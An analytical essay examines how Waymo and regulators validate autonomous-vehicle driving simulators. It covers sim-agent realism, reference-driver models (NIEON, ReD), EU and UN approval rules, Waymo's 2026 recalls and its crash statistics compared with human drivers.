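Waymo says the simulated traffic reacts naturally when the Waymo car brakes or swerves, but it gives no measurements to support this, such as how often simulated drivers brake too late compared with real ones. It also says that the Critic and "calibrated driving data" together let it measure driving quality precisely in any scenario, but it doesn't explain the calibration. The Critic couldn't show whether the simulated traffic reacts naturally, because it evaluates the Waymo car and not the traffic around it.

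The public WOSAC results don't show how good Waymo's own sim agents are. The leaderboard ranks submitted models. WOMD is a small selection from Waymo's recordings, and Waymo can train on the rest. Its internal simulator may also differ from the benchmark in update rate and duration, among other things. Waymo's agents could be far better than the leading entries, or they could share the same faults. Waymo has published research models such as SceneDiffuser, but these aren't necessarily the ones it uses to test new releases.

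### Comparing the AV with a reference driver

Waymo's structured tests address the narrower question of whether the AV avoids a crash at least as well as a good human driver once another road user has created a conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe the method in *Collision Avoidance Testing*. The tester runs the AV's software and a model of a human driver in the same situation, which calls for urgent braking or swerving, and compares collisions and the risk of serious injury. Waymo (2022) used these tests, among other methods, to decide whether its cars were ready to drive with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and later used them for new software releases.

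Because the tester chooses the conflict, the result doesn't depend on how often simulated drivers cause one. In the crash-rate formula, the test measures $P(A\mid x)$ for selected situations and leaves out $P(x)$. Other road users' reactions probably matter less, since a two-second conflict gives them little time to react, but they can still matter if the AV swerves towards a car in the next lane.

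In 2022, Waymo introduced a model of a human driver called NIEON, for non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. All real drivers look away sometimes, so none of them could meet the standard NIEON sets. In Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), the model's response time is measured from when events surprise the driver, and it is shorter when a car ahead suddenly brakes hard than when a danger develops slowly.

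In Scanlon (2026), Waymo's software prevented collisions in 12 of 16 simulated conflicts, and NIEON prevented them in 10. The software removed 93 percent of the serious injury risk, compared with 84 percent for NIEON. The abstract's claim that the software reduced this risk more than NIEON in every event can't be literally true, because NIEON left no injury risk in the 10 conflicts where it prevented a collision. The software presumably matched NIEON in those 10 and did better in the other six. A difference of two collisions is too small to show much about conflicts in general.

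In June 2026 Waymo (2026) presented ReD (Reference Driver), a more complete model developed with Delft University of Technology. While NIEON focuses on when a driver would respond, ReD also simulates what the driver believes about other road users, how those beliefs change, and whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict.

ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability the driver gave it. The training loss for next-token traffic models sums the same quantity. If an oncoming car starts drifting towards the centre line, surprise grows with the drift because the simulated driver expects the car to stay in its lane. Once enough surprise has built up, the driver reconsiders and picks the manoeuvre with the best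 expected outcome, allowing for the chance that the other car will correct itself. The driver keeps revising this choice while braking.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), a preprint that appears to describe the same model, compares it with findings on human drivers when a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car enters the lane, or another vehicle fails to yield at an intersection. Waymo considers ReD general enough for thousands of varied scenarios, but none of these three conflicts involves a pedestrian or cyclist, so comparisons in conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists would need separate evidence.

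ReD replaces the AV and represents a careful, competent driver, whereas sim agents represent the traffic around the AV, which should include careless drivers too.

Doing better than a reference driver in conflicts doesn't guarantee a lower crash rate either, because the AV may get into conflicts more often. In a Waymo study of fatal collisions, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues distinguish avoiding conflicts from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. Suppose that over some distance a person enters 100 conflicts and prevents 80 percent of the collisions, while an AV enters 300 and prevents 90 percent. The person crashes 20 times and the AV 30 times. To learn how many conflicts the AV enters, the developer needs road data or a simulation in which conflicts arise at a realistic rate.

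### The EU procedure for accepting a simulator

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out this approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. These vehicles must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

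Manufacturers may use virtual tests as part of their evidence. The regulation tells them how to establish the credibility of the toolchain, meaning all the simulation programs used together. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. In the original text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Version control.** The manufacturer stores every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, and can trace each result to the version and set-up behind it.
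2. **Expertise.** It documents why the people who validate and use the simulator are competent to do so. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement on this with its own.
3. **Data.** It documents the data used to validate and calibrate the models, and shows that the data covers what the simulator has to reproduce. For models with random behaviour, it measures the variance and makes sure that it can repeat any run exactly.
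4. **Scope.** It explains what the virtual tests are for, what the models assume, where they stop being reliable, and why the remaining gap between simulation and reality is acceptable. Tools whose errors could endanger people need a fuller assessment.
5. **Verification.** It checks the programs for logical and numerical errors, looks for inputs that cause unrealistic behaviour, and finds the parameters that affect the results most.
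6. **Validation.** It chooses measures, such as time to collision or the moment a vehicle starts to brake, and shows that simulation and reality agree within the limits it has set.
7. **Uncertainty.** It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the models, and calculates how much the final results could vary as a consequence. If they could vary a lot, it adds a safety margin.
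8. **Review.** It puts all this into a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the handbook and may run physical tests to check the complete toolchain.

Several of these steps would expose weaknesses in learned traffic. Step 5 would require a developer using *Apollo World* to report how strongly the AV's collision rate depends on the setting for aggressive driving. For step 7, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, so a developer could run the same AV among rule-based, next-token and diffusion traffic. If the crash rates differ, the spread gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, although all three approaches could share an error.

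Suppose a simulator predicts two crashes per million miles for an AV, compared with five for human drivers, and distracted drivers cause nearly all of the simulated crashes. If the true share of distracted drivers could be three times the share in the simulation, the AV's rate could be almost six. A safety margin that covers this uncertainty would make the AV fail a comparison it would otherwise pass.

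The procedure's main weakness is that the manufacturer chooses both the measures and the limits. For instance, the manufacturer could propose a realism score, which reveals very little about how the simulated traffic reacts to its AV. The regulation requires validation to fit the simulator's intended use, so an assessor has grounds to reject such evidence, but would need to know enough about traffic models to object.

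### The UN rules and US practice

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation also covers countries with other systems, such as the US.

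The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

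Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it has a commercial interest in a strict reading of that paragraph. Broad coverage also doesn't guarantee realism. A manufacturer could simulate a tailgater at every type of junction using a model that brakes more reliably than real tailgaters do.

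Many details are still undecided. The UN's guidance on interpreting the new rules was due for further revision in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. ISO, the international standards body, is in the final stages of drafting a standard for virtual test environments, but the standard won't cover the validation of individual models. Its examples are sensor and vehicle models, and it presumably won't cover traffic models either.

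The US has no federal equivalent of the EU's approval procedure. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a US developer largely decides for itself what it has to prove with its simulator, unless a state asks for more. NHTSA collects reports of incidents involving automated vehicles, and it can investigate defects and order recalls after certification. In January 2026 it asked for comments on the draft global rules, partly to help it decide how they might relate to future US action.

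### Two recalls in 2026

In spring 2026 Waymo recalled its driverless fleet twice for faults that had little to do with how other drivers behave. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. When it filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

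NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns freeway construction zones. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

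A simulator that represents the world as WOMD does couldn't have produced any of these situations, because the format doesn't include water, cones or temporary signs. The table shows what a simulator would need to expose each fault.

| Fault | What the simulator would need |
|---|---|
| Slowing but not stopping for water the car had detected | A flooded lane as an input to the planner |
| Giving other hazards priority over a construction zone | Cones and the other hazards as inputs to the planner |
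| Not recognising closure signs or a construction zone | Realistic camera and lidar data |

Testing for the flood fault wouldn't have required simulated sensor data, because the car detected the water but then responded wrongly. Developers could add a "possible flood" object to a simple simulator and check whether the planner stops. But they would first have to think of this test and decide that slowing down without stopping counts as a failure. Recognition faults are harder to test this way, because a simulator that gives the planner a correct list of objects skips the step at which the software failed.

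Simulated traffic could also make a road closure test misleading. Real drivers mostly keep out of a closed lane, which gives an AV another clue that the lane is closed. Sim agents trained on data without cones might drive through the closure, and an AV that takes cues from other cars would be more likely to follow them.

The filings don't mention simulation, so they don't show whether Waymo had simulated floods or roadworks, or what it found. Their chronologies list no collisions, so counting crashes might not have revealed these faults until someone was hurt. Five of the incidents happened in Phoenix on one day, and seven in the Bay Area on another. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, so a good average over past miles is less reassuring than it would be for thousands of independent drivers.

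### Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Its latest figures cover 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than estimated for human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. They had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists. Waymo calculates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes.

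Waymo's human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles already corrects for the roughly 32 percent of human injury crashes that go unreported. Carscoops overlooks this when it suggests that the cars are probably even safer than the published figures show, because human crashes are underreported while AV companies must report even minor ones. The gap between 3.77 and Waymo's own 0.67 comes to 840 crashes over 271 million miles, so the published number of crashes avoided must use the corrected rate. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent instead of 82, so even a large error in the correction wouldn't reverse the result.

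The figure for serious crashes is less certain because it is based on very few crashes. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, people would have had about 57 such crashes in 271 million miles, so a 95 percent reduction leaves about three. Allowing only for chance, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison, since the US average rate would produce only about three over the same distance.

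Waymo does the analysis itself and decides where and when its cars drive. It took them off freeways after the construction-zone incidents and keeps them away from likely floods, while the human rate includes people who drive in such conditions. The human rate also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the rate for careful, sober drivers. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also reports that Waymo's record is improving but comes with caveats. None of these points seems large enough to account for an 82 percent reduction, but they make its exact size uncertain.

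This record is much stronger evidence about Waymo's safety than any simulation result the company has published. But it covers only the past software releases that drove those miles and the roads they drove on, and it doesn't validate the simulator. A company could have safe cars and a poor simulator if its road tests and cautious expansion caught problems the simulator missed.

### Checking a simulator against the road

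A developer can check its simulator by predicting how a new release will perform and comparing the prediction with the release's performance on the road. The EU regulation requires a similar comparison every year, in which the manufacturer has to show that performance on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before the vehicle went on sale. The regulation doesn't specify a statistical test, and a small fleet would pass almost any test. Over a million miles, an AV as safe as Waymo's would have 0.67 injury crashes on average, so it wouldn't be surprising to see either zero crashes or two.

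The comparison becomes useful with more miles. Suppose a simulator predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the release then drives 30 million. If the prediction is right, the expected number is 21, and the actual count would usually fall between about 12 and 30. If the true rate is twice the prediction, the developer should see about 42 crashes and will notice. If it is only 20 percent higher, the expected number is 25 and the error will probably go undetected. Predictions of serious crashes are much harder to check, because at Waymo's rate there would be only about 0.3 in 30 million miles.

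Developers can learn more from common events, such as how the driver behind responds when the AV brakes. Suppose a fleet's AVs brake firmly 10,000 times with a car behind them, and the simulator predicts that the following driver will brake hard in 500 of those cases. If the fleet records 620, the simulated drivers are wrong by far more than chance would explain. The fleet collects data that the reaction benchmarks lack, on how people respond to this particular software. But the data cover only what the AVs already do, so they can't show how people would respond to a new release that brakes in unusual places.

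The developer should also compare each type of crash separately. If a simulator predicts 10 rear-end and 10 side collisions, but 16 of one type and 4 of the other occur on the road, its total is right but it would mislead anyone deciding which fault to fix. The developer also has to record the predictions before the results come in. If engineers adjust the simulated drivers to match last year's crashes, they need to test the simulator on this year's.

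The comparison also has to cover the same conditions, which an operator's precautions can prevent. Since 20 April 2026, Waymo has tried to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood. If its simulator now predicts that the cars would stop safely at deep water, ordinary service will provide very few cases to test that prediction.
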